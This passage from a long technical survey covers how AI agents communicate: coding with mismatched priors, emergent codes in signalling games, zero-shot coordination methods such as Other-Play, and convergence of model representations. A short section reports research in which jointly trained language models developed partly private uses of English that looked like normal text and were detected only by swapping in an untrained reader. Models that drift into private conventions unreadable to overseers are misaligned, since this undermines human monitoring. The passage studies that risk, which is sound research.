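H(P) + 2Δ + O(1) bits,

where O(1) stands for a constant that doesn't depend on the priors or the size of the catalogue. Juba and colleagues give this constant as 2, and Haramaty and Sudan as at most 3. With H(P) = 4, Δ = 2 and a constant of 3, the limit is 4 + 4 + 3 = 11 bits, compared with 20 for sending the item's number. A catalogue of a trillion items would need 40 bits for a number, but still only 11 under this scheme if the entropy were the same.

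The 2Δ overhead is close to the best possible. Braverman and Juba (2018) prove in *The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding* that every scheme that never makes an error has some pair of priors for which it needs nearly 2Δ bits more than a code for a known prior. Allowing occasional errors reduces the overhead if the priors differ widely. With Δ = 10, accepting a failure rate of 1 per cent reduces it from a little over 20 bits to under 18. Letting the receiver reply also helps, because a sender that gets no reply has to prepare for every receiver it might have. If the receiver can tell the sender when to stop, the overhead falls to roughly the relative entropy, the average of log₂(P(m)/Q(m)) over the items the sender might want, which is never more than Δ.

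Engineers meet a mild form of this problem when they use a language model to compress text. The sender and receiver run copies of the same model, which gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Their probabilities may not match exactly, because different hardware can round numbers differently. Adler and Tang (2026) write in *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* that with the usual coding method such a mismatch is "usually immediately fatal", because one wrongly decoded token changes the context for all the tokens after it.

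Hu and Tang (2026), in *A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch*, assume that the sender's and receiver's probabilities differ by at most a known factor, the same condition as Δ-closeness. The sender first indicates roughly how probable the next token is, then sends just enough of the token's codeword to exclude every other token that the receiver might place in the same range. On real data, this method compressed better than gzip, a common compression program. Separately trained models would be much harder to handle, since their probabilities differ for reasons besides rounding.

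### Ambiguity and redundancy in ordinary language

Juba and colleagues use their scheme to explain why ordinary language is ambiguous. In an unambiguous code, each codeword stands for the same item in every context. Because there are few short codewords, such a code for N items must give some item a codeword of at least log₂ N − 1 bits. For a million items this is 19 bits, even when both agents are already certain which item will be sent. A code can be much shorter if agents use context to choose between a codeword's meanings. For example, "Alice said that Bob lied to Eve" could mean that Bob lied to Eve or that Alice told Eve that Bob lied, but listeners usually know which meaning to expect.

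The scheme also explains redundancy. A speaker who can't see the listener's expectations may have to say more than the listener needs, as when the sender used 110 although 01 would have worked. An author can assume a smaller Δ when writing for colleagues than when writing for several disciplines, and so needs less redundancy. The students in the tangram experiment, who ended up with "the ice skater", may have shortened their descriptions partly because they learned more in each round about what their partner expected.

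In a refinement of the scheme, if an item has a short codeword to itself, the agents delete its longer ones, so those codewords have fewer possible meanings. People infer unstated meanings in a similar way. "You may step forward when your number is called" implies that you may not do so earlier, because a speaker who meant "at any time" would have said that.

The resemblance is limited because English words, unlike the scheme's, were not drawn at random, and because the scheme treats every mistake as equally bad. Juba and colleagues acknowledge that real speakers take more care to avoid some confusions than others. For example, a purchasing agent should be more careful to distinguish a part from a box than a grey bracket from a black one.

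### Without a shared random dictionary

The proof depends on the dictionary being random. For any pair of priors, a random dictionary is very likely to give short messages. But once the agents fix one dictionary, some pairs of priors may make too many of the likely items share codewords. Haramaty and Sudan also doubt that a real vocabulary is independent of its speakers' beliefs, since those beliefs may well have shaped it.

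There is a scheme that uses no randomness and sends O(H(P) + Δ + log log N) bits on average. The size of the catalogue matters very little, because log log N is about 4.3 for a million items and about 5.3 for a trillion. However, the O here hides a constant that multiplies the whole expression, so we can't tell from the formula alone whether the scheme sends fewer than 20 bits for a catalogue of a million.

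It is hard to make the length of a message independent of N. Suppose Alice and Bob have each ranked the same N films, and no film's position differs by more than two places between the rankings. Alice wants to tell Bob her favourite. Bob knows that it is one of his own top three, so two bits would be enough if Alice knew which three those were, but she only knows that they are near the top of her own list. If Alice and Bob share a random dictionary, a fixed number of bits is enough however many films there are. Haramaty and Sudan could not establish whether this is also true without one. In that case, if two rankings Alice might have are both compatible with Bob's ranking but have different favourites, she must send a different message for each. The problem is to find how many different messages this requires across all possible rankings.

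In a second scheme, the sender may give up on a message with a small probability ε. The dependence on N then shrinks to log* N, the number of times one must take the logarithm to bring N down to 1 or less. When N is a million, log* N is 5. However, the limit on the message length grows exponentially with H(P)/ε and with Δ log* N, so this scheme is mainly of theoretical interest.

Agents might also have dictionaries that are similar but not identical. In *Communication with Imperfectly Shared Randomness* (2018), Canonne, Guruswami and colleagues suppose that the receiver's copy has a few randomly flipped bits. The sender uses longer codewords, and the receiver accepts near matches. Messages become about 9 per cent longer if 1 per cent of the bits differ, and nearly twice as long if 10 per cent differ. The message length also includes a larger constant, and there is a small chance of failure.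 Some other tasks that take k bits with identical random strings can take a number of bits exponential in k with noisy ones.

These spelling mistakes are random and independent, so longer codewords can correct them. A supplier's private definition of "unit" is a different kind of error because it changes the word's meaning in the same way every time.

### When the agents differ over the question

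Sometimes the receiver needs only the answer to a question about the message. Suppose the seller's agent has to decide whether an order can ship on Friday. The buyer's agent has the order, and the seller's agent has the stock list and the firm's shipping rule. If the buyer's agent knew the rule, it could send only the k bits that matter. But it has only an approximate version of the rule, which gives the same answer in most cases.

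Ghazi, Komargodski and colleagues (2018) study this situation in *Communication with Contextual Uncertainty*. They prove that a single message of at most a constant times k(1 + I) bits is enough, where I is the mutual information between the two agents' data, which measures how much the order and the stock list reveal about each other. If the two are independent, I is zero and the message is longer only by a constant factor. The error rate also rises by about twice the share of cases in which the two rules disagree.

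If the agents' data are strongly related, a small difference between their rules can greatly increase the number of bits they must exchange. Ghazi and colleagues construct a case in which agents with the same rule need only one bit, but agents with slightly different rules need on the order of √n bits to do noticeably better than guessing, where n is the length of the sender's data in bits. If n is a million, √n is a thousand.

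Agreeing on a common rule first can require far more communication than sending the whole order. For a single decision, sending extra details of the order may therefore be better than negotiating a shared definition of "can ship on Friday".

### Agents with no common language

All these agents know, at least approximately, how to interpret each other's messages. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) drops that assumption. A user wants to achieve a goal with the help of a server, but doesn't know which of many possible servers it has or what language that server uses. A referee judges success from what happens in the outside world. In one example, a computer has to print pages on a printer whose file format it doesn't know.

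The user needs a sensing function, a test it can run itself to tell whether it is making progress. The test is safe if a lack of progress always leads eventually to a negative result. It is viable if, for each server, some strategy keeps getting positive results, perhaps after a settling-in period. The user lists all its possible strategies, tries the first, and moves to the next whenever the test turns negative. Because the test is safe and viable, the user eventually drops any strategy that keeps failing and reaches one that it never has to drop. Goldreich and colleagues prove that this achieves the goal with any server for which such a strategy exists. For tasks that end with a single result, no user can succeed with a whole class of servers unless a safe and viable test exists, according to Juba in *Compatibility among Diversity*.

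The user may never learn what the server's messages mean. Juba considers learning a partner's whole codebook too hard, citing Quine's argument about translation, and proposes judging communication by its effects instead. In the order for 500 units, a confirmation is not a safe test. Counting the delivered parts is safe, but the buyer can do that only after 6,000 have arrived. The theorem permits this failure because the user may fail a limited number of times before settling on a strategy that works.

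The number of failures grows in proportion to the position of the right strategy in the user's list, and therefore exponentially with the length of that strategy's description. No cleverer search avoids this in general. Suppose the server ignores every message that doesn't begin with a certain 20-bit password. If every round without progress counts as a failure, then for any user, some password causes at least 2¹⁸, or 262,144, failures on average. Goldreich and colleagues present their strategy as proof that the problem can be solved at all, and do not recommend using it in practice.

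A user with a good idea of what to try can do much better. In *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, Juba and Sudan (2011) assume that the server's designer had certain kinds of users in mind, and that the user has its own guess at what those are. They model both as probability distributions over user strategies. The time the user needs is polynomial in T/a, where T is the typical time for the users the designer expected, and a is the overlap between the two distributions. A user unsure which of two guesses is right can give each half its probability and lose only a constant factor. PostScript printers, for example, expect files to start with "%!PS-Adobe". A user with no idea of printing conventions would have to search for this string as if it were a password, but a user familiar with them would try it early. Training on human text probably gives agents a large overlap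 of this kind.

### What the theorems assume

The compression schemes need a known limit on the difference between the priors. If the true difference is larger, the receiver can pick the wrong item without detecting the error. In the small dictionary, a receiver that gave the hose a probability of 0.30 and the bracket 0.25 would read 110 as the hose. Juba and colleagues suggest starting with a small Δ and retrying with a larger one if a check fails. This works for a computer and a printer that can compare checksums, short numbers calculated from a document. Two agents would need to find an equivalent check on what they are referring to.

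If the receiver gives an item a probability of zero, perhaps because the supplier introduced it after the receiver's training cutoff, no finite Δ is large enough to cover the difference between the agents' priors. The agents can use the item's 20-bit number instead, but only if both of their catalogues include the item.

The schemes also assume that both agents are choosing from the same set of items. If item 40127 is a single bracket in the buyer's catalogue and a box of twelve in the seller's, the seller's agent can decode the codeword correctly and still send the wrong thing. A longer codeword would not help, because it can only rule out other entries in the catalogue.

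## Simulations of agents that invent their own code

The compression schemes give agents a dictionary to start from, but agents can also start with meaningless symbols and work out a code by practising together. Researchers have simulated this with small neural networks for about a decade, and the simulations show whether a code that works between training partners also works between strangers.

### The signalling game

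The philosopher David Lewis described the basic situation in *Convention* (1969). A sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and acts on it, and both gain if the action fits the state. In Lewis's example, a sexton hangs one lantern in a church tower if the enemy is coming by land and two if by sea. The opposite code would have worked just as well. Denamganaï (2026) explains in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that, for Lewis, a signal means only what its two users have come to use it for.

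The neural version is the referential game, in which a sender describes a target and a receiver must pick it out from several candidates. *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) rebuilt a well-known 2017 version of this game. Both networks receive the same two photographs, but only the sender knows which is the target. The sender's network assigns a probability to each of 100 symbols and samples one. The receiver's network takes that symbol and the shuffled photographs, assigns a probability to each photograph, and samples one as its choice. If the choice is right, both agents earn a reward of 1.

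At first both networks act more or less at random. Suppose the sender happens to send symbol 17 for a beaver and the receiver picks the beaver. A training method called Reinforce then makes each network slightly more likely to do the same again. Over many thousands of rounds, these successes build up into a code. In other experiments, the error signal passes back through the receiver into the sender, so the sender learns how a different message would have changed the receiver's answer. In both cases, the networks are trained only to communicate successfully with their training partner.

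### Why a code fails with strangers

Researchers test a code in self-play by pairing an agent with its own training partner, and in cross-play by pairing it with an agent from a separate training run. If there are n objects and n signals, a perfect code gives each object its own signal. There are n! such codes (n × (n−1) × … × 1), and all of them score 100 per cent in self-play.

With three objects there are six codes. Suppose the sender uses signal 1 for a bracket, 2 for a pump and 3 for a valve, and the receiver comes from another run that was equally likely to end in any of the six.

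- One code is the same as the sender's, and the receiver gets all three objects right.
- Three codes swap two signals and keep the third, so the receiver gets one object right.
- Two codes move every signal, so the receiver gets nothing right.

That makes 3 + 3 × 1 + 0 = 6 correct answers over six codes, or one object out of three on average. The two codes agree on an average of one object for any n, because a stranger's code gives each signal the sender's meaning with probability 1/n and there are n signals. Cross-play accuracy is therefore 1/n, the same as the receiver would get by ignoring the signal and guessing, and this problem can't be detected from the self-play score. With ten objects, there are 3,628,800 codes and cross-play accuracy is 10 per cent.

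### Other-Play

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer et al., 2020) proposed training agents to avoid choices that only a prior agreement could settle. In its lever game, two separately trained agents each pull one of ten levers. Nine of the levers give 1 point if both agents pull the same one, and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents trained by self-play learn to pull a 1-point lever, but which one varies between runs, so agents from different runs match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. The 0.9 lever is a better choice because it is the only one of its kind, so both agents can find it without communicating.

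Other-Play reaches this choice by changing the training partner. A symmetry of a game is a relabelling that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged, such as any reordering of the nine 1-point levers. Before each training game, the method applies a randomly chosen symmetry to the partner. In symbols, it looks for the pair of policies π₁ and π₂ (rules for choosing actions) that maximises

the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ,

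where J is the expected score. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂) alone.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players give hints about colour or number and try to build a stack of cards in each of five colours, scoring at most 25 points. The colours are interchangeable, so the game has 5! = 120 symmetries. Agents trained by self-play averaged 23.97 points with the partners they trained with and 2.52 with separately trained ones. Some had learned private conventions, such as hinting at one particular colour to mean "discard your first card".

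With Other-Play, the cross-play score rose to 15.32 and the self-play score barely changed. Agents trained without it but with an extra task, predicting whether a card was playable, scored 17.65 in cross-play. Combining the two methods raised the cross-play score to 22.07. Other-Play removes only conventions that treat one colour differently from another. One agent trained with it still used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which a new partner would be unlikely to guess.

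Other-Play cannot by itself produce a shared code when signals take no effort to send and all objects are equally common. The signals are then interchangeable, so when Other-Play randomly relabels a partner's signals, they carry no information and the agent has to guess. For Other-Play to work, the signals must differ in more than their labels, and so must the objects.

### Unequal frequencies and unequal costs

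*Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (Bullard, Meier and colleagues, 2020) takes two inequalities from the physical world. A robot that signals by moving its arm spends more energy on some movements than on others, and it needs to express some intents more often than others. Suppose three intents occur with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and three signals take 1, 2 and 3 units of energy. There are six codes that give each intent its own signal, and each uses a different amount of energy on average.

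| Cost of the signal for the 0.6 intent | For the 0.3 intent | For the 0.1 intent | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.2 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 2.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 2.3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 2.5 |

Only one code has the lowest cost, 1.5, so two agents that each find it will understand each other at their first meeting. If the intents were equally common, every code would cost 2 and the agents would have no way to choose. The codes would also have equal costs if every signal cost the same.

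In practice, training often fails to find the code with the lowest expected penalty. With five intents and ten signals, each signal carrying its own penalty, the pairs reached an accuracy of 0.97 in self-play. Cross-play accuracy was 0.15 when only the intents were unequal and 0.58 when the signals had penalties too. The 0.58 varied widely between pairs and is a modest gain, since a receiver that always guessed the most common intent would have scored 0.44. The two rarest intents had probabilities of about 0.11 and 0.09. If their signals have neighbouring penalties, say 4 and 5, swapping them raises the expected penalty by only 0.02, so training only weakly favours the right order. In a related task with simulated robot arms, Bullard and colleagues found that the rarer intents kept changing places during training.

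### Learning the symmetries

When several signals take the same energy to send, agents trained separately can again match them to different intents. In *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) used five intents and 17 signals, with one signal at the lowest energy level and four at each of four higher levels. The lowest-energy code that gives each intent its own signal assigns the lowest-energy signal to the most common intent and the four signals at the next level to the other four intents, in any of 4! = 24 ways. Two agents that learned such codes separately agree on the most common intent, which comes up 44% of the time, and on average agree by chance on a quarter of the rest, for an expected accuracy of 0.44 + 0.56/4 = 0.58. Bullard and colleagues measured 0.57 when they kept only the best self-play pairs.

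A slightly more expensive code avoids the ties. It gives each intent a cost level instead of a single signal, so that any of the four second-cheapest signals means the second commonest intent. Other-Play finds this code if its designers list the interchangeable signals. Quasi-equivalence discovery makes its own list:

1. Train several pairs independently.
2. For every two pairs, search for a relabelling that turns one pair's policy into the other's, and keep those that fit well.
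3. Train new pairs with Other-Play, using the relabellings found so far.
4. Repeat until agents do as well with strangers as with their own partners.

This reached an accuracy of 0.93 in both self-play and cross-play, as high as Other-Play with the correct list. When all intents were equally common, accuracy fell to 0.20, which is chance for five intents. When some intents were more common than others but signals were free, it was 0.27.

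*Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) broadens the idea of a symmetry. An ordinary symmetry preserves every rule of the game, whereas an expected return symmetry only has to turn each of the best self-play policies into another that scores equally well. (The definition uses policies that sometimes try inferior actions, so that a relabelling must also make sense after mistakes.) Suppose two agents earn a point if they both go left or both go right, but the point for going right arrives one step later. Swapping left and right changes the rules, so Other-Play with ordinary symmetries ignores the swap. But both conventions earn the same total, so a stranger could have learned either one.

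In Hanabi, Muglich and colleagues' agents each learned 11 such relabellings and scored 21.64 in cross-play, while agents with the full list of 120 colour symmetries scored only 8.61. The result was weaker in Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game. The average cross-play score rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162 to 28, so most of the gap between partners and strangers closed because the agents played much worse with their partners.

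| Task | Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanabi | Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | Hu and colleagues |
| Hanabi | Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | Hu and colleagues |
| Hanabi | Other-Play with extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 | Hu and colleagues |
| Five intents, all costs different | Unequal intents only | 0.97 | 0.15 | Bullard and colleagues |
| Five intents, all costs different | Unequal intents and costs | 0.97 | 0.58 | Bullard and colleagues |
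| Five intents, tied costs | Self-play | 0.95 | 0.24 | Bullard and colleagues |
| Five intents, tied costs | Other-Play | 0.93 | 0.93 | Bullard and colleagues |
| Five intents, tied costs | Quasi-equivalence discovery | 0.93 | 0.93 | Bullard and colleagues |
| Hanabi, different base method | Self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 | Muglich and colleagues |
| Hanabi, different base method | Other-Play | 23.81 | 8.61 | Muglich and colleagues |
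| Hanabi, different base method | Expected return symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 | Muglich and colleagues |
| Overcooked V2 | Self-play | 162 | 6.74 | Muglich and colleagues |
| Overcooked V2 | Expected return symmetries | 28 | 15.8 | Muglich and colleagues |

Relabelling actions and observations cannot turn some conventions into others. Suppose two strangers each pull one of three equal levers, see each other's choice, and pull again. They should both repeat if they matched, and otherwise both move to the lever that neither has pulled. Other-Play finds this plan, which gives an average of 4/3 matches over the two rounds. With only two levers, a pair that has matched can both repeat or both switch, and either plan guarantees a second match. But renaming the levers never turns "repeat" into "switch", so Other-Play doesn't prepare an agent that repeats for a partner that switches.

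### What strangers must already share

The agents in these cross-play tests never trained together, but their designers had agreed on the game and on a learning rule, and for Other-Play also on the list of symmetries. Without a shared learning rule, agents can fail to coordinate. In the lever game, an agent trained with Other-Play pulls the 0.9 lever and an agent trained by self-play never does, so the two would score nothing together.

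The agents also usually came from the same program, run with different random starting values. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether the program has to match. They used Other-Play to train agents for Yokai, another cooperative card game, with 11 versions of the program that differed in details such as network type and how the learning rate changed. Agents averaged 4.89 points with strangers from the same version and 4.85 with strangers from other versions. For this method and this game, an agreed learning rule was enough. But one team wrote all 11 versions, and they shared a base algorithm, so they probably differed less than two companies' programs would.

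Agents can also rely on something they both perceive. In *Drawing with Strangers*, Kim (2026) replaced symbols with sketches made of straight strokes. Kim trained 16 groups of agents, then had a sender from one group draw an image for a receiver from another, which tried to pick that image out of ten. For handwritten digits, success between groups rose from 23 per cent with one agent per group to 90 per cent with 256. For small colour photographs, it rose from 16 to 46 per cent as groups grew to 64 agents, although even members of the same group understood each other only 60 per cent of the time.

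An agent with many partners cannot rely on one partner's habits, and in larger groups the sketches came to look more like the images. Having many senders but one receiver, or one sender but many receivers, helped much less. Larger groups wouldn't necessarily bring symbolic codes together in the same way, because an arbitrary symbol doesn't resemble what it refers to, whereas a sketch of a 7 can resemble a 7 to any agent with similar vision. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), agents coordinate with separately trained partners through another perceptible cue, the direction of each other's attention.

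These methods are no longer the strongest on newer games. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) found in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* that coding agents built on large language models beat Other-Play in cross-play on Overcooked V2 and Yokai.

### Success without human concepts

Training partners can also communicate well without encoding anything a person would recognise in the images. Bouchacourt and Baroni trained 100 pairs of agents on photographs of 463 kinds of thing. They measured how similar each agent's internal representations of any two photographs were, then compared these similarities between agents. In successful pairs, the sender's and receiver's similarities had a correlation of 0.98, but either agent's correlation with the input was only 0.33. The input came from a network trained to recognise objects and already grouped photographs by kind. Two photographs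 of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 in the sender, while the similarity between a cabin and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

Bouchacourt and Baroni then gave the trained agents pure random noise in place of the photographs. The receiver still picked the sender's target 95 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, although a symbol that meant "beaver" should have been useless for this. Agents trained on a harder version of the task, in which sender and receiver saw different photographs of the same kind of thing, scored 87 per cent on noise. When the experimenters swapped the target within a pair of noise inputs, the sender's preferred symbol changed more than 99 per cent of the time. The symbols seem to have worked like "the one with more of this property" rather than like names. Bouchacourt and Baroni compare this to a conceptual pact, since the two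 agents agree with each other on how to use the symbols but not with anyone else.

The noise test shows that the code could work without concepts, but it does not rule out that the code carried some information about them. Agents trained in the harder version identified the right kind of thing from different photographs 83 per cent of the time, which they could not have done by comparing details of a single picture. But only 19 of the 100 training runs in that version succeeded.

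Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues later proved in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (2024) that the game itself allows such codes. Suppose the sender assigns each photograph one of 100 symbols at random, and the receiver knows the whole list. Two photographs then share a symbol only 1 per cent of the time. The receiver has to guess between them in those cases, so the agents succeed 99.5 per cent of the time. Giving similar photographs the same symbol would do no better. The proof assumes that the receiver can learn any list, which real networks cannot do. If the receiver instead has to reconstruct the photograph from the symbol, and is penalised more for larger errors, every optimal code groups similar photographs together.

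Arbitrary groupings make it even harder for agents that were not trained together to understand each other. A dictionary can translate between two codes that differ only in their labels. But if one pair of agents has a symbol for avocados and telephones, and another pair has one for avocados and cabins, no symbol-for-symbol dictionary can translate between their codes.

Other researchers changed the game to encourage more meaningful codes. Mihai (2019), in *Avoiding hashing and encouraging visual semantics in referential emergent language games*, altered the images and added tasks such as guessing how the sender's image was rotated. Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, gave the sender and receiver differently cropped, recoloured and blurred copies of each photograph, and had the receiver choose among 128. Without these alterations, pairs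 scored over 90 per cent on photographs and between 43 and 85 per cent on noise. With them, pairs scored about 82 per cent on photographs and 0.8 per cent on noise, which is chance. The higher-scoring pairs had been relying on pixel details. In *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (2023), pretrained vision networks that learned a common code also scored at chance on noise.

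This problem persists in recent simulations. In *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024), agents could tell ordinary photographs apart but struggled with Winoground, a set of image pairs whose captions contain the same words in a different order. *EmCom-Diffusion* (2026) proposes a new measure that turns an agent's message back into an image, because agents can score well in the game even when their code has drifted from what they see.

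### What small agents can show about large ones

The n! argument applies only to signals with no prior meaning. Two language models that have both read about brackets have learned how people use the word "bracket", so they don't have to choose among millions of equally good uses. The low cross-play scores of small agents therefore poorly predict how often separately trained language models will misunderstand each other in English. The scores are more relevant to signals that have no settled human usage, such as a status code or an abbreviation that two agents have made up during a long job. A third agent that joins later hasn't learned these signals, just as an agent in cross-play hasn't learned the code of a partner it didn't train with.

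Joint training can also cause ordinary words to lose their usual meanings. Denamganaï studied pairs of language models in which one model writes a short English explanation of another model's internal state, and its partner reconstructs the state from the explanation. The two train together and are scored only on the reconstruction. Denamganaï proved that if we consistently relabel all the explanations and have the partner undo the relabelling, any score based only on the reconstruction stays the same. Ben Zion and colleagues showed that training for reconstruction can lead to a code that groups similar things together, but it cannot determine which words go with which group.

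Denamganaï tested for private conventions by replacing the training partner with a reader that had never trained with the writer. With Qwen2.5-7B's explanations, the new reader did as well as the partner. With Gemma-3-12B's, the partner did better in some of the tests, which suggests that this pair had developed a partly private use of English. The explanations looked like normal text in both cases, and only the comparison between readers revealed the difference.

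## Experiments that connect models trained on different data

In most signalling games, networks start with symbols that have no meaning. Models already trained on photographs or text have learned a great deal. Before two such models exchange any messages, researchers can measure how similarly they organise what they have learned.

### Measuring similarity

A trained network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called an embedding or representation. We can think of each list as a point in space, with inputs that the network treats alike close together. The coordinates differ between networks, so comparing them directly is usually pointless, but we can check whether the same inputs are neighbours in both networks.

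The mutual nearest-neighbour score does this. Both networks process the same n items. For each item i, we list the k items closest to it in network A, written N_A(i), and the k items closest to it in network B, written N_B(i). The score is the average over all items of

|N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

the share of neighbours that appear on both lists. Suppose k = 3 and the item is a bracket. If its neighbours are a hinge, a clamp and a bolt in one network, and a hinge, a bolt and a shelf in the other, it scores 2/3. Identical networks score 1. Unrelated networks score about k/n by chance, or roughly 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 items.

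Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used this score to argue that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name compares training data to the shadows in Plato's cave, whose prisoners never see the real things that cast them. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks from a standard set had representations more similar to one another. Huh and colleagues then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and their captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models.

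Huh and colleagues suggest that few representations can serve many tasks at once, that larger models are more likely to find them, and that training favours simple solutions. They also prove a convergence result for an idealised world where every event has exactly one picture and one description, neither of which loses any information. In that world, certain learners that predict which observations occur together learn the same similarities from pictures as from text. Real captions leave things out, and more detailed captions raised the scores for how well language and vision matched. The best score was still only 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether to call that strong or weak.

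### Tests of the hypothesis

The size of a network can inflate similarity scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed this for centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole pattern of similarities instead of only the nearest neighbours. Unrelated networks get higher CKA scores when their representations are longer relative to the number of test items. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any two layers, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score.

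To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which picture and recorded the resulting scores. They set a threshold τ that at most about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceeded, then converted each real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if s was below τ. For example, a score of 0.55 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.25. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for the nearest-neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which things are neighbours but not on the distances between them. This may be too pessimistic about distances, because Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA. They therefore consider wider convergence an open question.

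How much two models agree on an item's nearest neighbours also depends on the size of the collection. Among 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be another vehicle. Among millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the collection from 1,024 to 15 million items, and the agreement score for 10 neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The score stayed stable when they let the number of neighbours grow to 1 per cent of the collection. Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

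The results are better for two models of the same kind. In the larger collections, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. When Koepke and colleagues gave six language models descriptions of photographs from a single category, the models' similarity rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98, even across model families. This is encouraging for agents that run on language models, although the descriptions were of everyday things, not a supplier's stock.

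Some of the similarity between language models comes from their design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average similarity (CKA) of 0.864 for untrained models with random weights and 0.612 for trained ones, so training had made them less alike. High scores may also reflect associations between topics. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), related concepts clustered together in three of four models, but true synonyms did so in only one. Synonyms matter more for whether agents refer to the same things, because an invoice and a payment are closely related, but an agent that confuses them could pay a bill twice or fail to pay it.

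### Translating between embedding spaces

If two models arrange texts in the same pattern, it should be possible to align their embedding spaces without a list of matching texts. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* with a method called vec2vec. They embedded a million short texts with one model and a million different texts with another, then trained a small network to map each embedding into a common space and from there into the other model's space.

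The translator had no matching texts to learn from, so it was trained to meet several indirect requirements. A second network learned to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, and the translator learned to make this harder. Translating an embedding into the other space and back had to return it to its starting point, and embeddings that were close together before translation had to stay close together afterwards.

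Jha and colleagues then translated the embeddings of 65,536 new texts in batches of 8,192. They checked whether each translation was closer to the other model's embedding of the same text than to any other embedding in the batch. It was for 82 to 100 per cent of the texts, depending on the pair of models. Three of the five models were built on BERT, and their embeddings matched each other almost perfectly without translation. For all other pairs, the untranslated embeddings matched about 0 per cent of the time, so vec2vec had found a correspondence that comparing them directly did not show. Training vec2vec was unstable, and the results come from the best of several attempts.

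The translators worked much less well on medical records. Several pairs of models matched fewer than 15 per cent of the records, and one pair matched 1 per cent. The models may represent medical language differently. The poor results could also be because the translators were trained only on general questions and passages from Wikipedia, or because medical records resemble one another, which makes the right one harder to find.

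### Why similar geometry does not supply a common word

Distances alone may not determine which point in one model corresponds to which point in another. Suppose two models both place "item", "box" and "pallet" in a row with equal gaps. Reversing the row leaves every distance unchanged, so the distances cannot show which end is "item". Such symmetry is rare among thousands of irregularly spaced texts, which is probably why vec2vec succeeds.

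A more serious problem is that an embedding reflects how a model treats a word in general, whereas agents need to know what the word refers to in the current exchange. Two copies of one model have identical embeddings and score 1 on every measure above, but they could still misunderstand the order for 500 units if they were given different documents. Agents that exchange text also never see each other's embeddings, so somebody with access to both models would have to build a translator like vec2vec.

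*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related objection to the Platonic hypothesis. Without a criterion for what a representation is about, a match between two models could be a spurious correlation. The paper suggests judging representations by how models use them in a task. Referential games are one such task, because the receiver has to pick out the object the sender means.

### Seven vision networks joined by small trained layers

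Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues imagine two robots from different manufacturers that need to refer to the same object. In *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, they used seven existing vision networks with several different architectures and did not change the networks' weights. Six were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, though one of these was trained without the labels. The seventh was trained on another collection, COCO.

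Each sender had a small trainable layer that turned the network's representation of a photograph into a message of 16 or 64 numbers. The receiver had its own trainable layers, which turned each of 64 candidate photographs into a list of the same length. It then chose the photograph whose list was most similar to the message. The sender's layer had at most 264,000 adjustable weights, compared with over 20 million in each vision network. The two agents' layers trained together, with the error signal passing from receiver to sender.

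With 64-number messages, pairs with different networks identified 99.2 per cent of new photographs, and pairs with the same network identified 98.6 per cent. With 16-number messages, the figures were 95.3 and 99.3 per cent. Mahaut and colleagues also trained all seven networks together with constantly changing partners, and the networks learned one common code. Accuracy averaged 98.2 per cent over the 49 combinations of sender and receiver.

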